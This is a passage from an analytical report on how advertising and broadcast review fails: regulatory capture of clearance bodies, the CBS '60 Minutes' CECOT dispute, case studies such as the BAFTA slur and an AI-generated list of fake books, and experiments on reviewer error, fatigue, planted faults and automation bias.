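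Wicks approximated station size by the number of people in the sales and scheduling departments, and measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is high when a few stations have most of the market. Stations don't publish their accounts, so Wicks estimated profitability from whether a station belonged to a network, whether it broadcast on the stronger VHF band, and how it ranked in its market. The regressions related these measures to the weekly hours spent on clearance, the number of subjects on which the station had a policy, and the number of outside sources it consulted.

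| | Hours on clearance | Subjects with a policy | Sources consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Profitability | 0.03 | 0.23* | 0.24* |
| Size | 0.06 | 0.24* | 0.08 |

The figures are standardised coefficients, and an asterisk marks those that chance is unlikely to explain. A coefficient of 0.23 means that, with the other factors held constant, a station one standard deviation more profitable had policies on 0.23 standard deviations more subjects, or roughly one extra subject. Stations typically had policies on 11 or more.

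Market concentration made no difference to clearance, though Wicks had expected stations with little competition to be more casual about it. More profitable stations had more policies and consulted more sources, which is consistent with poorer stations being unable to afford to be strict. Poorer stations also ran more programme-length commercials, which fill a whole slot with advertising. But profitable stations were usually network affiliates and may have adopted a network's policies. Neither size nor profit predicted the hours spent on clearance in the regressions, though larger stations spent more time on it in a simple comparison that left out the other factors.

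The study therefore offers only weak support for capture through ownership. Profitability, size and the other factors together explained about 12% of the variation in the number of policy subjects and 6% of the variation in sources. More importantly, a station can ignore its own policy, so to show that the need for money made stations lenient, Wicks would have needed to know which ads they accepted, ideally by comparing how rich and poor stations responded to the same doubtful commercial.

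### Rules that the industry writes for itself

French companies made many voluntary climate commitments that required them to give up little. A 2021 law invited companies to sign "climate contracts", one main purpose of which was to significantly reduce advertising for environmentally harmful products. According to Lepetit and colleagues, official evaluations found that at least two-thirds of the 219 contracts included no commitment to do so. Companies preferred to promise staff training and greener campaign production. The ARPP also signed a contract, but eight of its ten commitments either gave no way of showing progress or lacked precise indicators to track over time.

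France's food charter, which Arcom oversees, had clearer targets and better results. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of food ads around children's programmes that promoted the least healthy products fell from 59% to 17%. The companies kept their promise, but it covered programmes that made up less than 0.5% of what children watched in 2018. At the hours when most children were watching television, 58% of food advertising was for products of low nutritional value.

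The British code is harder to fault on these grounds. Advertisers, media owners and clearance bodies sit on BCAP, but Ofcom must approve every change to the code. The alcohol rules are written strictly enough that most outside raters thought cleared ads broke them. Even the marketing academics thought so, though they saw fewer breaches per ad than the health experts did. If the industry has softened those rules, it has probably done so by interpreting them loosely.

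An industry can also benefit from rules that are too strict, as the US Justice Department argued when it sued over the NAB's limits on commercial time. The British rule against denigrating other products protects established advertisers from newcomers, which may be why SodaStream's ad was found to break it. Bottled-drink companies buy a lot of television advertising, so Clearcast's owners could have lost revenue if the ad annoyed those companies. No evidence has emerged that this risk affected the decision. Clearcast could settle the question by showing how it had treated ads that mocked products whose makers buy no airtime.

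### CBS and the report on a Salvadoran prison

Network standards departments answer to the company whose programmes they review, which can expose them to pressure from above. In December 2025 CBS News held back a *60 Minutes* report on 252 Venezuelans whom the Trump administration had sent to CECOT, a notoriously harsh prison in El Salvador. The network had already advertised it for Sunday 21 December. Bari Weiss, who had become editor-in-chief that October, made the decision known by early Saturday.

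NPR's *CBS News chief Bari Weiss pulls '60 Minutes' story, sparking outcry* (2025) quotes two unnamed people at the network who said that senior producers, news executives, lawyers and standards staff had all formally reviewed the report. Sharyn Alfonsi, the correspondent, gave colleagues the same account and called the decision to pull it political. Her team had asked the White House and two government departments for interviews or comment. She argued that if officials could stop a report by refusing to appear in it, the network had given them a "kill switch".

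Weiss gave reasons in a memo to the producers, which Axios' *Scoop* (2025) printed in full. Weiss wrote that other outlets had already exposed conditions at the prison and that the report needed to add something new. Weiss also objected that the report did not properly explain the administration's legal argument or include interviews with senior officials. It mentioned that nearly half the men had no criminal history without spelling out that more than half did, and it gave the number sentenced in the United States for violent offences but not the number charged. A good editor asks questions like these. Weiss sent the producers phone numbers for two officials, and people familiar with Weiss's thinking told Axios that the aim had always been to delay the report, not kill it.

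Some of the memo's criticisms were stronger than others. Two sources told Axios that the administration had provided comments that the team left out of the first draft Weiss saw. But Just Security, a legal forum, defended the report's summary of the administration's position on deportation without due process, and thought Weiss got the law wrong.

The report aired on 18 January 2026. Weiss's critics could compare it with the original because a Canadian broadcaster had mistakenly put the December version online. Bauder (2026), in *‘60 Minutes’ airs report on Trump deportations that was suddenly pulled*, found the body of the report unchanged. CBS had updated the introduction and added administration statements at the end, along with details of two deportees' tattoos. No official gave an on-camera interview.

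Both sides can find support in this. Some of the added statements dated from before 21 December, so the original left out relevant material that was already available. But if a few lines at the end were enough to make the report acceptable, CBS could probably have added them in December. The report ran even though the interviews Weiss had asked for never took place.

The owners' business interests are another reason for suspicion. Paramount, the parent company of CBS, had paid Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit over an earlier *60 Minutes* interview. The Ellison family then bought Paramount in a deal that needed federal approval. By December the new owners wanted approval for another takeover, of Warner Bros. Discovery, and Trump had publicly complained about the programme that month. The owners therefore had a motive, but this does not show that anyone acted on it. CBS insisted that it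 had always meant to broadcast the report once it was ready.

CBS News's head of standards, Claudia Milne, had also left in October, soon after Weiss arrived. TheWrap's *CBS News’ Standards Chief Claudia Milne Exits as Part of Newsroom Shift* notes that Milne's farewell memo did not mention Weiss, so the departure is not evidence of pressure.

The dispute grew in 2026, when CBS dismissed Alfonsi, her fellow correspondent Cecilia Vega and the executive producer Tanya Simon in late May, and the correspondent Scott Pelley on 2 June. NPR's *Firings at CBS' '60 Minutes' reflect the fight for media control* (2026) reports that Vega complained of attempts to put political bias into reports, and Pelley of pressure to include falsehoods and unverified claims. CBS said that Vega's account was "not based in reality". The new executive producer, Nick Bilton, told Pelley that he was dismissed for insubordination,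 and CBS News (2026) quotes Bilton's letter, which objected to a "performative display of hostility" at a staff meeting.

Yet the same management did not suppress every report unwelcome to the government. On 25 October 2026, it broadcast a report on migrants sent to countries that American judges had ruled unsafe for them (CBS News, *How some deportees end up in countries U.S. judges ruled off limits*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security attacked the report for omitting that one deportee, now married to a woman, had claimed in an asylum application to be gay. Darcy's *The ‘60’ Blame Game* (2026) reports that the reporting team left this out deliberately because publicity could endanger the man in Mali, where homosexuality is a crime. The *New York Post* reported that Weiss and Bilton had not known about the decision. If so, the episode gives some support to Weiss's view that the programme's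 existing checks were inadequate.

The CECOT case therefore doesn't establish whether there was political bias, but it does show that approval by standards staff did not protect the report. Anyone who wanted to influence the outcome didn't need to influence the staff, because the editor-in-chief could overrule them. A fairer test of Weiss's motives would be whether CBS also held back reports that helped the administration when the administration's critics had not appeared on camera.

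### What limits capture

Broadcasters have a financial reason to want honest clearance, because they are liable for what they show. How strong that reason is depends on the chance and the cost of being caught. A broadcaster that cared only about money would prefer lenient clearance of a doubtful ad if

r > p × L

where r is the income it would lose by being strict, p is the chance of an upheld ruling, and L is what that ruling would cost it. If between 60 and 1,200 cleared ads a year break the code and 15 lead to upheld rulings, p is between 25% and about 1.25%. Suppose a channel expects £100,000 from a campaign and a strict review would cost it £5,000, mostly through delay, because the agency would change the ad and run it anyway. Leniency would then pay unless a ruling cost the channel more than £20,000 at the higher chance of being caught, or £400,000 at the lower.

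An ordinary ruling against an ad probably costs a channel at most its income from the rest of the campaign, but a channel that repeatedly ran blatantly false ads would risk a fine from Ofcom or the loss of its licence. Liability is much less likely to deter a channel from running an ad that only hints at something forbidden. However, if most refused ads come back with minor changes, the channel loses little income from refusals and has little reason to pressure its reviewers.

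Rivalry between advertisers also limits capture. The American networks built it into their challenge procedures, and the company that complains is as valuable a customer as the one it complains about. Rivalry does not help when a whole industry benefits from leniency, as drinks companies do if reviewers allow ads to hint at social success, or carmakers do if reviewers allow vague environmental claims. Capture is therefore likely to be worst on subjects like these. Outsiders have criticised the British and French systems most over alcohol and the environment, although they may have focused on these subjects for other reasons.

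In Britain, the separately funded ASA checks Clearcast's work and publishes the cases where they disagree. It upheld complaints in 15 of its 21 television rulings in 2025. Even if it picked the stronger cases, it probably would not have upheld so many if it wanted to protect Clearcast. France's ARPP is more open to suspicion because it reviews ads before they run and also houses the jury that hears complaints about them.

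### Companies that review their own output

When an AI company has its own staff check what its models produce, it combines all four routes to capture: it pays the reviewers, makes money from what they approve, writes the policy they apply, and can overrule them. CBS is in a similar position with its standards department, but it also has a broadcasting licence to protect. A platform that reviews other companies' AI-made ads is closer to Clearcast's owners, because it sells the space but does not make the ads.

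Pressure would probably affect the overall system more than individual decisions. One ad or answer among millions is worth very little to the company, so a manager has no reason to argue about it. The manager can save far more by cutting the number of reviewers, the time they spend on each item or the share of output they see. Reviewers at the ARPP already work under tight limits of this kind, and the ARPP's members could raise the budget.

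Competitors could still expose misleading ads if they can see them. Lepetit and colleagues recommend that French officials systematically monitor the public ad registers that European law requires large platforms to keep. Competitors could use the same registers. But they cannot see most of what a chatbot writes for a single user, so they cannot challenge it.

Legal liability is harder to reproduce. Lepetit and colleagues regard online platforms as the main obstacle to enforcing advertising rules in France, because European law largely leaves a platform's regulation to the country where it is based. The French regulator can punish a French television channel but may not be able to punish a platform based in Ireland.

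A company can copy the published record of disagreements without waiting for a new law. It could log every case in which a manager overrules a reviewer and publish how often managers released material and how often they held it back. If they released it in 90 out of 100 cases, either managers are putting sales first or the reviewers are too strict. Outside readers could find out which is true by judging the same 100 items blind.

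## Case reports: items that passed several reviewers

Items that break the rules also get past reviewers who have no obvious reason to be lenient. In four recent cases, official findings and statements from the people involved show who handled the item and roughly what each of them was looking for. The BBC left a racial slur in an awards ceremony it broadcast on a delay, American newspapers printed a list of invented books, and the ASA ruled against advertising for two horror films.

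All four cases became public because an outsider noticed the fault, so they cannot show how often review fails or which cause is most common. They leave out faults that nobody noticed and most of those that reviewers caught in time. The horror ads are also not typical of Clearcast's known mistakes, since the ASA most often disagrees with Clearcast about misleading claims. But case reports do show the order of events, and therefore where someone could have stopped the item.

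### A slur in a delayed broadcast

The BBC showed the British Academy film awards on a delay on the evening of 22 February 2026, which gave an edit team in a truck at the venue time to make cuts. John Davidson, a campaigner whose life with Tourette's syndrome inspired the film *I Swear*, was in the audience. Tourette's can make people shout offensive words involuntarily, so BAFTA, the academy that runs the awards, had agreed with the BBC to brief the audience, prepare lines for the host and cut any involuntary racial language. Advisers on the BBC's editorial rules were also on site.

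The reviewers therefore knew about the risk and had a clear rule. Prolific North's *“A genuine mistake” BBC responds to broadcast of racial slur at BAFTAs* prints most of a letter to MPs in which Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, explained what went wrong. Davidson first shouted a racial slur while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award, and nobody in the truck heard it on the live feed. Within ten minutes he shouted the slur again, as Wunmi Mosaku accepted an award, and this time the team heard it and cut it at once.

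Soon afterwards the team in the truck began to receive reports, some of them from BAFTA, that somebody had shouted a slur. Because the team had just removed the second slur, it assumed the reports were about that one and was less likely to look for the first. The reports could have referred to either incident. If they had named the people on stage, the team would have known which part of the recording to check.

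After the broadcast, more reports of the first slur came in. The on-site team did not believe viewers could hear it, and the programme stayed on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, overnight. On Monday morning staff took the matter to the chief content officer, who authorised the programme's removal, and it was offline at 11.47. The night before, someone could have checked whether the slur was audible by playing back a few minutes of the programme.

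The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit, which rules on complaints about the BBC's output, found three breaches of editorial standards in the BAFTAs programme: broadcasting a racial slur, failing to edit it out even though the programme was delayed, and leaving it on iPlayer until the next morning (STV News, *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur*). The unit accepted that the mistake was genuine, especially because the team had cut a later slur (TheWrap, *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a 'Clear Breach' of BBC Editorial Standards*). That cut is good evidence that the team did not mean to broadcast the first slur.

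BAFTA commissioned a separate review from the consultancy RISE Associates and published its conclusion in April. The review found that BAFTA had not fully appreciated the risk of a live broadcast appearance, that people had not escalated early warning signs, and that there was no clear operational command structure (BAFTA, 2026). It dealt with BAFTA's planning, so it does not explain why the BBC's editors missed the word. But if one person had been in charge of collecting warnings, somebody might have compared what people in the hall had heard with what the team in the truck had cut.

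Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) lists 129 complaints by 2 March, of which only two arrived on the evening of the broadcast and 80 the next day. Some of the people who complained the next day had probably watched the programme and waited until morning, but others may have learned of the slur from the news. Ofcom closed all the complaints because complainants have to go through the BBC's procedure first.

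### A reading list with invented books

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that nobody at either paper seems to have been responsible for checking, whereas the BBC's editors knew that finding the slur was their job.

The list appeared in "Heat Index", a 64-page supplement. The list recommended 15 books by real authors, but ten of the books did not exist, according to Mariotti's *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake, AI-Created Book List?*. One of the ten was *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende.

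The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had put the supplement together in February with the help of AI. In a Facebook post that PEN America quotes, Buscaglia claimed to vet AI material as carefully as possible but said of the book list, "I missed this content entirely". About three months passed between the writing and the printing, so the mistake was not due to a lack of time.

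Buscaglia's client was King Features, a syndicate that sells comics, puzzles and articles to newspapers. It said Buscaglia had not disclosed the use of AI, and it stopped working with Buscaglia. With disclosure, an editor would have known which kind of mistake to expect, but an editor could have looked up the books on the list without knowing how it was written.

The Inquirer printed the supplement on 15 May and the Sun-Times on 18 May. The Inquirer's publisher, Lisa Hughes, said that its newsroom was not involved in producing this or other syndicated features (Fortune, 2025). A vice president of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that the company had not reviewed the section or earlier inserts like it (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). As far as these accounts show, the only person who was supposed to check the books on the list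 was the one who had generated it.

The newspapers' practice was probably reasonable at first. The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years, and a comic strip contains few facts to get wrong. A list of new novels needs more checking because every entry contains a factual claim, but neither paper seems to have changed its checks to suit the material.

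Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the Sun-Times had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%. The cuts can't have helped, but they are unlikely to be the main cause if the paper did not read its inserts before the cuts.

A very small check would have been enough. Suppose an editor had picked three of the 15 titles at random and looked them up. The chance that all three were real is

5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13 = 0.022,

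so the editor would have found at least one invented book about 98% of the time. Even a single title would have exposed the problem two times in three. The check worked so well only because most of the list was false. If the AI had invented one title in 15, looking up three would have found it only 20% of the time, and the editor would have needed to check the whole list to be sure.

According to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025), a book podcaster was the first person to notice the problem and posted about it on Threads. By then the supplement had passed through a writer, a syndicate and at least two newspapers. King Features said a "handful" of publications had used it.

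### Horror ads and the wrong audience

In April 2023, British on-demand services carried two ads for *Evil Dead Rise*, a horror film rated 18. They showed a woman with dirt on her face rising from a bath, blood on people's faces and limbs, and a hand shooting through a gap in a door to grab a child by the throat. These images were easy to spot, unlike the slur and the invented books.

Clearcast had seen both ads, limited them to after 9pm and barred them from programmes made for or likely to appeal to under-16s. The distributor, StudioCanal, then contacted the services to make sure they knew about the restrictions. Channel 4 told the ASA that it had entered the restrictions in its scheduling systems, and Channel 5 said its sales house had confirmed that the 9pm limit was in place. Sky said it relied on Clearcast to rate the advertising on its platforms. ITV said it had also kept the ads out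 of family viewing after 9pm.

Eight people complained that the ads were unduly distressing. The ASA decided that the restrictions had done enough to protect children. But several complainants had seen the ads during programmes unrelated to horror, and the ASA found the ads too frightening for a general adult audience at any hour. It upheld the complaints and told StudioCanal not to show the ads again during on-demand programmes for general viewing.

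Clearcast had therefore recognised the right kind of problem but underestimated its severity. A later broadcast time would not have solved it, because the ads needed to be shown only around programmes whose viewers might expect horror. In another case, the ASA upheld complaints about an ad with suggestive scenes that viewers had seen between 8pm and 9pm. Restricting that ad to after 9pm would have met the objection.

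Clearcast's reasons for choosing 9pm for *Evil Dead Rise* are not on record. Lewis Silkin points out that the ASA apparently did not ask for them, although it would have for an ordinary television ad. Clearcast's staff may have overlooked adults who dislike horror, or considered them and decided they could cope. The first would be a gap in what the staff looked for, and the second an ordinary difference of judgement.

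Clearcast did explain its decision on a television ad for a more recent horror film, *Lee Cronin's The Mummy*. It had limited the ad to after 7.30pm because of its dark tone and two brief shots, one of a pale hand on a woman's face and the other of a creepy girl staring at the camera. It gave more graphic versions later times. One viewer complained about the scheduling in April 2026, and the ASA found the restriction sufficient.

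The same campaign's posters failed, although they had also been through several checks. They showed a mummified face with one eye swollen shut. Global, which sells advertising space on the London Underground, sent them to the Copy Advice team, which responded positively. Bauer Media Outdoor, which ran a digital billboard campaign, believed that compliance was the advertiser's responsibility and that judging the posters' suitability was not its role, but it kept them at least 100 metres from schools.

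The standard list of schools left out nurseries, and one of the posters was visible from a nursery. But the ASA would have ruled against the posters anyway, because it thought the face looked like a realistic depiction of a dead child and the image would distress young children wherever they saw it.

Warner Bros had tried to avoid this kind of ruling by leaving out violence and threat and giving the character a neutral expression. A reviewer looking for gore, weapons or menace would have found nothing to object to. But a still, expressionless face can look dead, and the ASA based its decision on the grey skin, the vacant eye and the cloth that resembled a shroud. The ruling gives no reason for the positive advice, so the Copy Advice team may have missed the resemblance to a corpse, or noticed it and thought it acceptable in an ad for a film about a mummy.

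### Sorting the faults by cause

Most of these failures had more than one cause, and a check that would have prevented one failure might not have prevented another.

| Cause | Where it occurred | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owned the check | Book list, at the newspapers | A named editor who looks up a few titles |
| Each stage relied on another | Book list; *Evil Dead Rise*; *The Mummy* posters | A second reader who has not seen the first decision |
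| Attention was on a different risk | *The Mummy* posters; possibly *Evil Dead Rise* | A reader who describes the item before seeing any list of risks |
| Right category, wrong severity | *Evil Dead Rise* | Comparison with earlier rulings on similar ads |
| A warning matched to the wrong incident | BAFTA ceremony | A time or a speaker's name with each warning |

In three of the four cases, reviewers relied on another stage of review. Four cases are far too few to show that this is the main problem, and such reliance is also normal when nothing goes wrong. British channels routinely leave it to Clearcast to judge content, and the ASA upholds complaints against very few of the ads they show.

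Involving more organisations does not necessarily make a mistake more likely to be caught. In the *Evil Dead Rise* case, Clearcast and four broadcasters all handled the ads. Suppose a reviewer has a 70% chance of recognising that such an ad is too strong for general viewing. If all five had watched it and decided independently, the chance that they all missed the problem would have been 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If only Clearcast judged the content and the others applied its restrictions, the chance was 30%.

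Five full reviews of every ad would also cost about five times as much, and shared clearance bodies exist largely to avoid that duplication. A channel could instead reserve its own review for ads with the strictest limits. In this case, one more person would have checked whether the ads suited the programmes around them, and the channel knows those programmes better than Clearcast does.

At the BAFTA ceremony, a better rule for handling repeated reports would have helped more than extra reviewers. A whole team missed the first slur, but the people who heard it warned the truck. The editors could still have caught the mistake if they had treated each new report as a possible second incident until they had replayed the recording. This rule would waste some time, since most repeated reports probably concern the same fault, but spending a few minutes checking tape is far less serious than broadcasting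 a racial slur.

If King Features had sent newspapers a short record with the supplement, listing what its staff had checked and who had done it, an editor in Chicago could have seen whether anyone had confirmed that the books were real. The record would not have helped if the entry was false or the editor did not read it, but an editor who did read it would have been unlikely to mistake a blank beside "book titles" for a completed check.

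## Experiments on people who review: rare faults, fatigue and trust in machines

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers miss faults by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find. Case reports cannot provide this rate. Most of the experiments test people searching for tumours in X-rays, weapons in luggage or letters on a screen. In newer experiments, people check the output of an AI system.

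### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's sensitivity from their threshold for objecting, both of which affect the error rate. Items that break the rules look more suspicious on average than items that don't, but the two groups overlap because some misleading ads look innocent and some honest ones look dubious. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups as the reviewer perceives them, or how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The threshold is how suspicious an item has to look before the reviewer objects.

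If H is the share of breaches that a reviewer catches, and F is the share of compliant items to which the reviewer wrongly objects, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is the sensitivity, c is the threshold, and z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 84% of breaches and wrongly objects to 16% of compliant items has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. A colleague who is equally good at telling breaches from compliant items but more reluctant to object might have a threshold of 1. That colleague would wrongly object to only 2% of compliant items but would catch only half the breaches.

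Telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient moves their threshold, which reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both missed breaches and wrongful refusals, a clearance body has to improve reviewers' sensitivity, perhaps through training, better evidence or more time.

### Rare faults

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like the X-rays that airport screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

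A higher miss rate could matter a great deal in a large review queue. If 0.5% of 100,000 items break the code, a reviewer who misses 7% of those 500 items lets 35 through, and one who misses 30% lets 150 through.

Later researchers looked for the effect in other settings. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to change their previous answer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. None of the radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in one sitting. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most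 Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which hardly ever appeared.

| Study | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% (in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers final | 10% (in 50%) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, answers correctable | 4% (in 50%) | 10% (in 2%) |
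| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Baggage game | 8% (each in over 1%) | 73% (each in under 0.15%) |

Fleck and Mitroff also recorded false alarms, so sensitivity can be separated from threshold. Volunteers whose answers were final wrongly reported a tool in 0.70% of empty displays when tools were common and in 0.06% when they were rare. By the formulas above, their sensitivity was about 3.7 in both cases, so the whole increase in misses came from a higher threshold.

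The volunteers' error rates from the block with common targets would produce 50 missed breaches and about 700 wrongful refusals in the queue of 100,000. Their rates from the block with rare targets would produce 155 missed breaches and 60 wrongful refusals. The higher threshold cuts total mistakes from about 750 to 215, which is sensible if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but not if one missed breach does more harm than six wrongful refusals.

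Many of the misses in this experiment were slips. The volunteers took less than three seconds on average, and when tools were rare they got used to pressing the "absent" key. Volunteers who were allowed to correct themselves initially missed 27% of the rare tools, but they noticed most of their mistakes and cut the figure to 10%. This is encouraging for designers of fast review queues, because an "undo" button is easy to add. But Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the option to correct answers would help radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

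The radiologists' results are the most relevant to professional reviewers. Their false alarms fell from 27% in the later sitting to 20% in the clinic, which again suggests a higher threshold, although the difference could be due to chance. If they had told the cases apart equally well in both settings, their misses would have risen from 12% to only about 17%. They missed 30% in the clinic, which implies that they also told the cases apart less well there, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because there were only 50 healthy cases. The settings also differed in more than prevalence, since everyone in the later sitting knew it was a test.

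The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the later sitting, each was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

The baggage game complicates this, because one kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. Some of the ultra-rare items may have been harder to see, but the gap in detection is very large. A clearance reader who asks for changes to ads every day may still see an ad with an unintended racial message only once in several years.

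### Expectation, feedback and wandering minds

People may raise their threshold for reporting a target because they learn that targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, reduced the share of displays with a target from 80% to 20%. Misses rose among 106 people who were told after each search whether they had been right. Another 98 people, who did the same searches without this feedback, missed no more targets than before but raised more false alarms.

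The second pattern resembles how people widen a category when clear examples become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who failed to detect rare fake IDs, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people began to call purplish dots blue as blue dots became rare. Similarly, if seriously offensive ads became rare, advertising reviewers might start to refuse mildly tasteless ones without noticing that their standard had changed.

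A large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, also found that feedback made people more cautious about reporting rare targets. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed rare targets more often even though they received no feedback. They were told how common the tools would be, which may have had the same influence as feedback.

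Attention also matters. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they were asked whether their minds had been on the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this explained the bulk of the low-prevalence effect. The participants were paid volunteers doing a duller job than watching commercials, though reading thousands of nearly identical product descriptions might be just as dull.

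### Long sessions and breaks

The idea that attention fades during a watch goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth tested this in a laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions. They also did worse after half an hour. Rules based on this research still govern some work. American airport officers could spend only 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray machine, although Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that the limit's origin was unclear.

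The evidence from real work is much less alarming. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 specialists in England who read the mammograms of more than a million women. The specialists found as large a share of the cancers late in a session of up to 200 cases as at the start, even though most of them worked for more than two hours without a proper break.

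The readers also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on. They recalled 4.7% of women for further tests at the start and 3.2% by the 200th case, while the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the recall rate went back up, but the readers did not find more cancers.

A similar study in Norway found that cancers detected fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries raised their threshold for flagging a case as the session went on, and that this led Norway's readers to miss some cancers because they were working at a different point in the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

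The clock watchers probably did so much worse because the clock hand's jump was over in an instant, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished. Most clearance work is like mammography in this respect, because a reader can reread a script or replay a film. The BBC team that listened for slurs on a live feed had a task closer to Mackworth's.

Airport screeners' performance also depends on who controls the pace. In one study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they wanted found as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20 minutes. But performance declined over time when bags arrived quickly. This suggests that a clearance body should worry less about the length of a shift than about a queue that forces reviewers to decide before they are ready.

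In the mammogram study, readers recalled 44% more women at the start of a session than at the end, although the women seen early were no more likely to have cancer. If clearance readers change in the same way, a borderline ad would be more likely to pass late in a session, which is unfair to agencies whose ads are reviewed early. Shuffling the items wouldn't remove the inconsistency, but it would keep the same advertiser from being reviewed early every time.

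### Planted faults

If people miss faults because they seldom see any, a manager can show them more. Airports do this with software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. They use it mainly to train screeners and check how each one performs.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of the real displays. In one block they also saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either scattered throughout or grouped in the middle. Both arrangements helped them find more of the real targets, with no significant increase in false alarms.

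However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. People looked first at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, but the planted targets didn't make them look at more of the display.

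In clearance, planting ads with false price claims would probably help reviewers find other false price claims. It would do little to help them find a breach that nobody had thought to plant, such as the racial message that the ASA saw in the Sanex ad. A mixed set of planted ads would include more kinds of breach, but each kind would appear less often, and the students' gains were smaller for targets that made up a smaller share of the planted ones.

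Planting enough items to change reviewers' expectations would also take a lot of work. In the first experiment, the scattered targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To raise the prevalence in a queue of 100,000 items from 0.5% to even 10%, a manager would have to add about 10,600 bad items, giving reviewers over 10% more to read. Measuring reviewers' performance takes far fewer planted items. If reviewers missed 30% of 50 planted breaches, the estimated miss rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem.

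### Second readers

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of breaches would together miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent. In the example with 500 breaches, that would reduce the number missed from 150 to 45. The reduction is smaller if anyone with the same training would overlook certain breaches. Suppose both reviewers always overlook the same 10% of breaches, and each misses a further 20% through separate lapses. Together they would miss about 14%, or 72 breaches.

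A second reader also adds wrongful refusals. If each reader wrongly objects to 1% of the 99,500 compliant items and either can refuse an item, wrongful refusals almost double, from 995 to about 1,980. English breast screening limits this by sending disagreements to arbitration. But most centres in the trial that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used let the second reader see the first reader's decision, so the two readers' mistakes are less likely to be independent.

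According to Becker and colleagues, one study found that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it did not. The unsuccessful attempt was one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that false alarms rose with it.

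A second reader can be worth having even if rare faults remain harder to find than common ones. A pair that misses 5% of common faults and 15% of rare ones still shows a low-prevalence effect but does much better than one person who misses 10% and 30%. In a direct comparison, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve detection over double screening. Planting is cheaper, so a reviewing body might still choose it for material where a mistake does little harm.

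### Checking a machine's work

Reviewers of AI output also risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice without enough checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two resulting errors. People may accept false output, as when a reader trusts an inaccurate AI summary of a clinical study. They may also miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a reader skips an ad's small print because the software flagged nothing.

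In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

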